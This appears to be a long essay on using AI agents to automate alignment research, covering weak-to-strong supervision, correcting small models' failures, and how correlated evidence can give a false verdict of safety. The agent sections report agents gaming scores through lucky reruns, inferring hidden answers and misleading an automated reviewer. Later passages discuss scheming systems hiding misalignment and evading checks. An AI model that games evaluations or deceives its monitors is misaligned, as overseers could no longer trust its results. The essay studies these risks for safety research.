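The experiment differs from the real problem in at least two ways. Today's models have learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, so the right answers may be unusually easy to elicit. A superhuman model may also predict human judgments so accurately that it imitates its human supervisors' mistakes more easily than the student model in the experiment imitates a small model's. A high PGR is therefore only indirect evidence that people could supervise a superhuman system.

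### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

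Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried the same task. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion. They shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, but they had no access to the correct answers. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

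The two people worked far fewer hours and were adapting existing methods, so people could score higher than 0.23. Still, 0.97 is far above the score of about 0.2 that most earlier methods reached on this problem.

Many of the agents' methods worked by selecting which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different types of example and corrected the teacher's labels using the student's first guesses. The researchers understood and verified these methods in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, at least when scores already show which methods are worth reading.

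### How far the methods carried over

The researchers next applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and pieces of code were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

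They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. (Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78.) The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects its set-up was at fault, because it tried only a very simple way of getting the model's first guesses. One trial of one method is weak evidence, but someone who had read only about the 0.97 would probably have expected a clear improvement.

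The agents tended to find methods that exploited features of the particular models and data they worked with. The 0.97 figure would have been just as accurate and just as easy to overinterpret if a tool had proposed the method and a person had measured the result.

### How the agents gamed the score

Gaming a metric means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The agents did this in several ways:

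- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. That is a sensible way to check code, but it bypassed both the teacher and the student.
- Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best, and built on it.
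- Some worked out a few of the hidden answers from changes in the score they received.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified the gamed entries. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

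Researchers often test a method on data that differs somewhat from the data used to develop it, hoping that shortcuts will stop working. The maths and coding shortcuts still worked, presumably because the new problems had the same quirks as the old ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend trying such methods on entirely new datasets.

Only an agent could have probed the scoring system on its own, but a tool could suggest the shortcut on maths problems without any intent to deceive. A person who tested the suggestion would see an excellent score and might conclude that the tool had found a way to supervise stronger models.

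### Ten alignment failures

The second study dealt with behaviour that developers already try to prevent. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the agents for training methods that would correct one failure at a time. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

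The score was again the share of a gap that a method closed, this time between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

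| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in a clever disguise | 67% |
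| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

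The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method before they knew its result, and a separate benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers also used Petri, a tool for the kind of automated auditing that Leike cites as evidence of progress. The methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

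This is much better evidence than a single benchmark score. In the honesty example, the equivalent would be finding that the training method also reduced false claims in other subjects, in unscripted conversations and in a bigger model. The developer would then have good reason to think the method did more than teach the model to recognise impossible coding tasks, but still wouldn't know how a far more capable model would behave when nobody could check.

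### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The contributors had up to eight hours per idea, and the team implemented each idea and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

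On deception, the winning agent methods from several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with an average of 20% for all the ideas that people submitted. When Anthropic compared the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents' method did only 20% better.

The people also never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

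Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. People may therefore contribute little by suggesting methods for problems like these. Their judgement matters more in deciding what to measure.

### The best of many noisy runs

Trying 150 methods also creates a statistical problem. Every measured score includes some luck, and the highest score usually includes more good luck than most.

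Suppose that 150 methods are all equally good, and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top-scoring method will score about 8 points above its true score. With 10 methods the excess would be about 5 points, and with 1,000 about 10. An error of 3 points is realistic, because the benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average, and a score near 50% on 200 examples has a standard error of 3.5 points.

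Luck on this scale can't explain the large gains in the table, but it could easily determine which of several similar methods ranks first. A fresh test of the winner removes this bias, because its earlier luck does not carry over. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the audits and the tests on larger models, so the Petri results are less biased evidence about the chosen methods than the hidden benchmark scores.

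Someone who asks a tool for 150 methods, tests them all and publishes the best one will overstate how good it is, even if they are honest. The same is true if 150 teams test one method each and only the most successful team publishes.

The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its method. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 is among the methods that the study reports, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

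The 39 cases are only those caught by the monitor, a Claude model that read the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down such plans, but warns that future models may not.

### A capability check that missed a pattern

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following (meeting every explicit requirement in a request). For each test, they calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true score, before and after training. A method failed only if the new interval lay entirely below the old one.

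With 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were so wide that a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed the check.

Instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Every drop was within the margin of error the check allowed, so all ten methods passed.

Ten small drops out of ten are harder to attribute to chance than a single drop would be. If training had no real effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The runs were not fully independent, because the ten failures shared five starting models. But even if runs with the same starting model always moved together, the chance would be only 1 in 32.

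The check was also more lenient than a standard significance test, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. A standard test would have counted a drop of about 8 or 9 points as significant, so those five methods would probably have failed it.

Chen and colleagues report all these drops and explain that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't establish that capability is unchanged. In its shorter account, Anthropic says that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". Someone who read only that account would wrongly believe that capabilities hadn't dropped, even though the check worked as designed and the full report gives the correct figures. The harm here is modest, but a summary could misreport the results of a check for a dangerous property in the same way.

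### Choosing what to measure

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works. They contrast it with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where flawed human judgement lets errors through. Benchmarks remove that judgement from the assessment of each method, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and the study includes several experiments on how much that choice matters.

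In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of three. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on another they had not seen. On two other unseen benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Anyone who checked only the first unseen benchmark would have thought that the method worked in general.

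The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own scores, but each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the tests that team had not worked on.

A model can also look safer just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week correcting ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check got a combined score of 21.6 out of 100. Another got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become too reluctant to help. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed for this reason.

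The researchers had expected this shortcut and prepared a check for it. Without that check, they would have chosen a method that scored more than twice as well but made the model worse to use. The check could not have caught a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

A higher score may also be less informative near the top of the ranking. For two failures, the researchers audited the winning method, one from the middle, one from near the bottom and one from the bottom. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

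| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the bottom | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the worst method and the middling one. The winning method did no better than the middling one on deception. The worst method left the model more deceptive than no training did, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

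This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just four methods for each of two failures. Researchers may have little more to learn from the benchmarks after a certain point, or the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. Returns may also have continued, but too slowly for the experiment to detect. If the first explanation is right, a developer that keeps raising its scores could believe it is making steady progress long after progress has stopped.

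Some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new, so the agents had no score to improve. These failures may be the most important, since a problem too minor to measure in today's models could become dangerous in later ones.

### A weaker model that trained a stronger one

In all of this work, a strong model was improving much weaker ones. During a tool period, people would instead want the AI they already have to help make a more capable system safe. Chen and colleagues ran an early trial of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods.

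The AI system tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure.

The result is impressive but weaker evidence than it first appears. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so a high score partly reflects training towards that audit. The researchers did reject solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. But the trial covered only ten failures, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

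The two models were also close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. People could understand and evaluate what both models wrote. The trial gives some reason to hope that each generation of models can help align the next, but it gives little evidence about whether this would work across a large jump in ability.

### What a tool could contribute

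Much of the agents' success seems to have come from trying things and learning from the results. While developing the first study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude to produce a large set of specific research ideas in advance, as a tool AI might. The results were much worse than when agents developed their ideas as they went along. The ideas produced in advance clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.

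The comparison with human researchers may show the same effect. The 28 people were in much the same position as a tool that answers one question and gets no feedback. The agents had hundreds of chances to improve, which probably explains some of their lead.

A tool can still take part in this process if a person runs its suggestions and reports the results. A reliable score would quickly expose most of the bad ideas, however convincing they sounded. At ten experiments a day, trying 150 methods would take three weeks. That is much slower than the agents, but it should be acceptable to a developer that has already agreed to wait.

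## How separate results add up to a false verdict of safety

A developer deciding whether to build or release a new AI system may have benchmark scores, audits, studies of the model's internal activity and experiments on smaller models. Somebody has to combine these results into an overall safety assessment, which can be badly wrong even if every result is correct.

### From proxies to a probability

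According to Bowkis and colleagues, an overall safety assessment has to determine whether the next system will scheme. The tools that helped produce the evidence may be honest. The assessment could be a formal document or one person's judgement. A developer might even rely implicitly on a survey of its research staff, who have probably all read the same papers.

The assessor has to judge how much each proxy reveals about scheming and how the pieces of evidence relate to one another.

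Suppose the developer in the honesty example follows up the fall from 29% to 1% with nine more studies. It tests the model's honesty about medicine and law, has an AI auditor question the model, and looks for signs of deceit in the model's internal activity. All the results are good, and each write-up correctly describes its result as moderate evidence. But all ten studies might depend on one theory of how models work. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, which explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the human-like character it has taken on in training. If that theory is wrong about the next system, all ten could mislead at once.

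### Ten reassuring papers

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developer initially thinks the next system is as likely to scheme as not, then reads ten papers that each report a reassuring result. Each paper had a 0.9 chance of doing so if the system is safe and a 0.45 chance if it schemes, so each one halves the odds of scheming.

The odds start at 1 to 1. One paper makes them 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Ten papers make them 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

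Multiplying like this is correct only if the papers are independent, meaning that once you know whether the system schemes, one paper's result tells you nothing more about the others'. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption. If they do, each paper has a 0.9 chance of a reassuring result whether the system schemes or not. The calculation then goes as follows:

- If the system is safe, the chance of ten reassuring results is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, whether or not the assumption holds.
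- If the system schemes and the assumption holds, the chance is 0.45¹⁰, or 0.00034.
- If the system schemes and the assumption is false, the chance is 0.349 again.
- Weighting the two scheming cases by 90% and 10% gives 0.9 × 0.00034 + 0.1 × 0.349 = 0.0352.
- Since scheming and safety started out equally likely, the probability of scheming is 0.0352 / (0.0352 + 0.349), or about 9%.

The risk is more than 90 times as high as it looked, even though nobody has misreported anything. In general, if *q* is the chance that the shared assumption is false, the odds of scheming after *n* reassuring papers are *q* + (1 − *q*)/2ⁿ to 1.

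| Reassuring papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with a 1% chance of a false shared assumption | Risk with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

The risk in the last column never falls below 9.1%, however many papers there are. An AI tool can help a developer produce more papers quickly, but papers after the first ten barely lower that risk.

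Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general point about reports that put a catastrophe's probability very low. Such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader has to allow for a flaw in the argument:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

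In the example, ten reassuring results raise the chance of a false shared assumption from 10% to 18%. The risk of scheming is 0.1% if the assumption is true, but still 50% if it is false, because the papers then provide no evidence about scheming. The total is 0.1% × 0.82 + 50% × 0.18, which is about 9% again. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the 0.1% would barely change the total.

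People who know that AI-written research contains mistakes may give each paper less weight. Discounting each paper separately doesn't work when a tool can keep producing more, because the doubt that matters is about all of them together. A reader who lets each reassuring paper reduce the odds of scheming by only a sixth puts the risk at 14% after ten papers, which is more cautious than the correct 9%. After 100 papers, the same reader puts it at about one in 80 million.

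### When unanimous results are a warning

Additional good results can even weaken the case for safety. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed this with the same kind of model in *Too good to be true* (2016). In one of their examples, witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, and if it is, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

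The ten papers behave similarly if a false assumption makes a reassuring result certain instead of 90% likely. The probability of scheming then falls to about 16% after five papers, but it is back up to 20% after ten and reaches 32% after 20. Tests that work should sometimes give false alarms. With these numbers, about two out of 20 studies of a safe system should look worrying, so a developer with 20 good results out of 20 has some reason to suspect its methods. (It should also ask whether anyone left out the bad results.)

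### Where the common errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues trace these correlations to the AI, the human reviewers and the research process.

Copies of one model share their weights and training data, and were all trained to score well on the same reward model. A comment on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is trustworthy mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and less because individual scientists have good judgement. If one model does most of the field's research, that protection largely disappears. This applies to tools as well as agents. Ten researchers who each ask the same tool what their experiment implies may all get the same mistaken inference and think they reached it independently.

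Reviewers share biases too, and they may overestimate how much an AI's agreement adds to their own opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent when they overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. It cites several studies that found people doing this. An alignment researcher has read much of the literature that the tool learned from, so the two would probably agree quite often even where the literature is wrong.

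Papers can also be connected through their methods. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but other connections are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated. For example, if two coins are tossed and a third is placed heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, no two of the coins are correlated, but any two determine the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and they would all fail at once if the next system learned how.

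Developers may also ask a language model to combine the results. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) warns that such models now routinely combine several texts that derive from one source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models it tested are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence. But it also found that a model adopts another system's error more readily if the error matches an answer the model already finds plausible. An AI asked to assess papers written by a copy of itself is in this position, because the two tend to find the same answers plausible.

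### Why debate does not solve the problem

Debate and similar methods are better at breaking a claim into parts than at putting them back together. In the original version of debate, the parts form a deductive argument, so the conclusion is right if every step is right, and one bad step is enough to reject the argument. Bowkis and colleagues object that the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities connected in complicated ways.

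Suppose a judge hears two debates and correctly concludes that each of two tests would miss a scheming system 45% of the time. The judge still doesn't know how often both tests would miss it, because neither debate covered whether the tests tend to miss the same systems. Both would miss it about 20% of the time if the tests are independent, and 45% of the time if they always miss the same systems.

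A critic could raise the connection between the tests as a separate issue. That would be useful, but the judge would then have to decide how strong the connection is, which is another fuzzy question. With ten papers, there are 45 pairs to consider, plus all the larger groups. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not suitable for evaluating overall safety assessments, and they list developing better ones as an open problem. They suggest testing whether AI systems can correctly combine forecasts of events known to be correlated, which would at least show how well the systems do this.

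### Why experience may come too late

In most fields, real-world results eventually expose an overconfident assessment. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Giving it to patients is much more informative, but they may die if it fails.

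Developers who want AI to make money can move along this range gradually. They can have it trade with pretend money, then real money, and eventually let it try to increase the value of a whole company. The risks grow, but a company could survive several failures and learn from each.

The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it, and people may then discover a mistake too late to correct it, as in Wentworth's story. A first year without incident wouldn't prove the safety assessment right, because a scheming system could have good reasons to wait.

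Safer tests help only if they reveal problems. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that training on human approval makes tests less likely to reveal them, so a later disaster is more likely to come without warning.

### Can developers learn from weaker systems?

Some researchers think this picture is much too pessimistic. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be fine because they learn from their mistakes, just as engineers improve bridges after one collapses. If progress is gradual, no single new model should be able to take over, and each aligned model can help align the next, as in Leike's plan.

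Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns this into a plan for early systems with about the ability of a human expert. The developer sets up about half a dozen largely independent ways to detect misalignment, such as audits, studies of internal activity and monitoring after release. When one of them finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The plan doesn't assume that any single check is reliable, but it would be very hard for a system of this ability to evade all of them.

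How well combining checks works depends on whether they fail independently. If six checks each miss half of all misaligned models, and their failures are independent, only 1 in 64 misaligned models gets past all of them. But if one misaligned model in ten is of a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least 10% will get through.

Repeated attempts also weaken the checks. If training produced a misaligned model every time, and each model had a 1 in 64 chance of passing, 50 attempts would more likely than not produce at least one that passed. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure and thinks that thousands of rounds might do no real harm if the developer has excellent versions of all the checks, but that a handful could do harm if it has only two or three checks and is unlucky.

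The main reply to the optimists is that success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. The misaligned models they have found wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and revealed their misalignment in invented scenarios, so people could see what was wrong and confirm that they had fixed it. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better, and notes that models are already improving at recognising tests. The optimists can fairly point out that developers have learned a lot from these cases, but most of what they learned concerns failures that people can see.

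The two sides also disagree about how large the steps between models will be. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* observed that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. If that remains true, each safety assessment has to extend only to a slightly more capable model. But the gaps may grow if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. Even if they stay small, they can eventually add up to a model on which the original methods don't work. Anthropic itself says that the plan's main assumptions will probably start to fail for systems well beyond human ability, and hopes that AI-assisted research will have produced something better by then.

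*all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts that experiments on weaker systems probably won't teach people how to align superhuman ones, but argues that every technical plan has this gap, not only learning by trial and error. That seems right, and it is a reason to compare plans by how large a gap they leave. A tool period may have a particular difficulty here, because if developers really build no agents during it, they will have fewer failed agents to learn from.

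### The "Automation collapse" argument

*Automation collapse* (2024), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, argues that people would save less work than it seems if they let AI invent alignment methods and only tested which ones work, without judging the AI's reasoning.

The essay compares three ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In the first, people design a safety method and AI fills in details, such as explaining what each part of a network does. In the second, AI designs the method and people judge it by familiar kinds of experiments. In the third, AI designs the method and people also check the reasoning behind it. The studies of measurable problems in the last section mostly used the second arrangement, since agents invented the training methods and people chose the benchmarks.

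Irving and colleagues claim that the middle arrangement amounts to the one where people design the method. If the developer trusts an AI-designed method only because it passed certain experiments, then the developer's real safety method is to let an AI search and keep whatever passes. People designed that procedure, so they need to show that the experiments would catch an unsafe system. They could instead work out afterwards why the AI's method is safe, but then they would be checking its reasoning. Limiting how hard the AI searches for a method that passes doesn't solve the problem either, because they would need an argument that the limit is strict enough.

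As a commenter put it more simply, a process's results are evidence of safety only if you have reason to think an unsafe process would have produced different ones. In the worked example, that reason is the shared assumption, and more papers of the same kind cannot supply it.

Another commenter asked why the arrangement in which people check the AI's reasoning doesn't collapse as well, since people would need grounds for thinking that they accept only good arguments. The objection seems fair, though it applies to human research too. It suggests that the collapse is a matter of degree, and that a developer should ask how good its grounds are for trusting each kind of check.

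*Automation collapse* says that a scheme that collapses in this way might still speed up research a lot, but recommends looking for a version with less automation, which would be easier to analyse and secure and could use weaker models. This supports using AI as a tool, since a person can set the structure of a study and ask the tool to fill in the details. But if the tool proposes a method and a person runs the usual tests on it, the person still has to explain why passing those tests means that the method is safe.

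### Making the assessment less fragile

The simplest remedy is to write down what each result depends on. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. These diagrams link claims to the assumptions behind them and attach probabilities to the links. In the worked example, adding the shared assumption to the diagram would change the answer from 0.1% to 9%. A tool could help by listing what each paper assumes.

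A map can't show an assumption that nobody has noticed. The developer could add an entry for "something we have all got wrong", but its probability would be little more than a guess. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* tests a cruder rule for cases where the connections are unknown, which is to count reports from the same source only once. Treating all ten papers as a single paper would give a 33% chance of scheming. That is too high if the other numbers are right, but it is a safer mistake than 0.1%.

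Mapping is most useful if it changes what people study next. An eleventh paper of the same kind would lower the risk from 9.2% to 9.1%. A study that tested the shared assumption and cut its chance of being false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to 1.1%.

This is also the best argument for relying on fewer but more decisive studies. With less evidence to combine, there are fewer connections to get wrong, and reviewers can spend longer on each study. However, somebody has to choose the studies, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that letting an AI do it means trusting its judgement about which ones matter. They suggest having an AI design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second AI would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would show how much the new ones capture. This could save reviewers a lot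 of time, but if all the original papers shared a false assumption, new studies that let the second AI predict every conclusion correctly would probably share it too.

Varied methods reduce the risk more directly. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument helps if it is independent of the first, because both would then have to be flawed to leave the conclusion unsupported. Suppose five of the ten papers study the model's behaviour and rely on one assumption, while the other five study its internal activity and rely on another. If each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, ten reassuring results would leave a 1.6% chance of scheming instead of 9.2%.

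Using models from several developers probably helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree with each other when both are wrong. Such agreement is more common between models that share a developer or an architecture, but also between more accurate models, so better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

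If errors are normally distributed and equally large, *k* sources whose errors have correlation *ρ* provide as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.78, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because some events surprise even excellent forecasters, who would then all be wrong together. Nobody has measured the correlation for conceptual alignment research. Still, a second developer's model is easy to consult, and its disagreement would be informative even if its agreement is not.

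Using varied methods reduces the risk only so far, because the methods may share a deeper assumption. Both the behavioural and the internal studies might assume that the next system works much like the present one. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and all ten papers are therefore misleading, the risk goes back up from 1.6% to 6%.

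## Replication and tests with known answers

A developer can't recheck every result behind a safety assessment, but it can recheck the few that matter most. It can use replication, which means having somebody repeat a study to see whether the claim holds up. It can also test its checkers on cases where the answer is already known. Both methods can find errors that someone who only reads the paper would miss. However, "replication" covers several kinds of check, and the easiest ones do little to catch convincing mistakes.

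### Four ways to check a study

In the honesty example, false reports fell to 1%. Someone who still doubts that the training method makes models honest could do any of four things.

| Check | In the honesty example | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Run the team's own files and see whether the rate is 1% again | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files |
| Rebuild the method from its description | Write new code using only the paper | Bugs in the original code, steps the paper leaves out |
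| Test the claim on new models and data | Train other models, and try impossible tasks in law or medicine | Lucky runs, quirks of one model or dataset |
| Test what the measure means | Look for a model that scores well and is still dishonest | A correct number that supports the wrong conclusion |

A result can hold up when someone reruns the original code but not when someone rebuilds the experiment from its description. In the RLHF study in section 2, the training code cut the texts too short, so every rerun would have given the same figures. Someone who rebuilt the experiment would probably have given the models the full texts and got a different result.

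The fourth check is the hardest, because someone must first think of how the score could be good for the wrong reason. It also matters most for catching a tool's convincing mistakes, since the numbers in a paper with such a mistake may all be right.

### What a second check adds

In section 3's first example, 20 of 100 results were sound. The check passed 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones, so it accepted 18 sound and 8 unsound results. The table shows what happens if every accepted result must then pass a second check.

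| Second check | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as the first | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Passes half of the unsound results that fooled the first | 16.2 | 4 | 20% |
| Independent of the first | 16.2 | 0.8 | 5% |

A second check is very valuable, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked various AI systems to review them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Running the same model three times didn't catch any more errors, but pooling the findings of all the systems caught 93.

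The systems' misses were still far from independent. Seven of the 100 errors got past all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking. If the systems had missed errors independently, at the rates they did, the chance of even one error getting past all of them would have been about 2%. In all seven cases Litvak had deleted something from the paper, and the systems were bad at noticing omissions.

Pooling also leaves a person with many comments to sort through. The eleven systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

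### A result that people could reproduce and still misread

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a good example from human alignment research. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a language model "knows", as distinct from what it outputs. If it worked, people could get true answers from a model even when they couldn't judge the answers themselves.

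The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals. The researchers write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's internal activity for each version. From each "yes" recording they subtract the average of all the "yes" recordings, and they do the same for "no", which reduces the effect of the word itself. Then they train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true.

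Nobody tells the probe the right answers. If *p* is the probability it gives to the "yes" version and *q* the probability it gives to the "no" version, training minimises

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident that one of the two statements is false. The researchers argued that truth has this structure and that few other features inside a model would.

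Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by showing them wrongly answered questions first. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's did not fall. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, objected that this was weak evidence because the other five models had hardly been misled.

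A few months later, Roger reran the experiments after major bugs in the code had been corrected. Roger (2023) reported in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that CCS did find something that worked across datasets. But untrained probes with random settings averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, and more than 20 unrelated probes were about as accurate as the one CCS found. Burns replied that the team had never claimed to find a uniquely good probe, and that going from 75% to 95% accuracy would still remove four-fifths of the errors.

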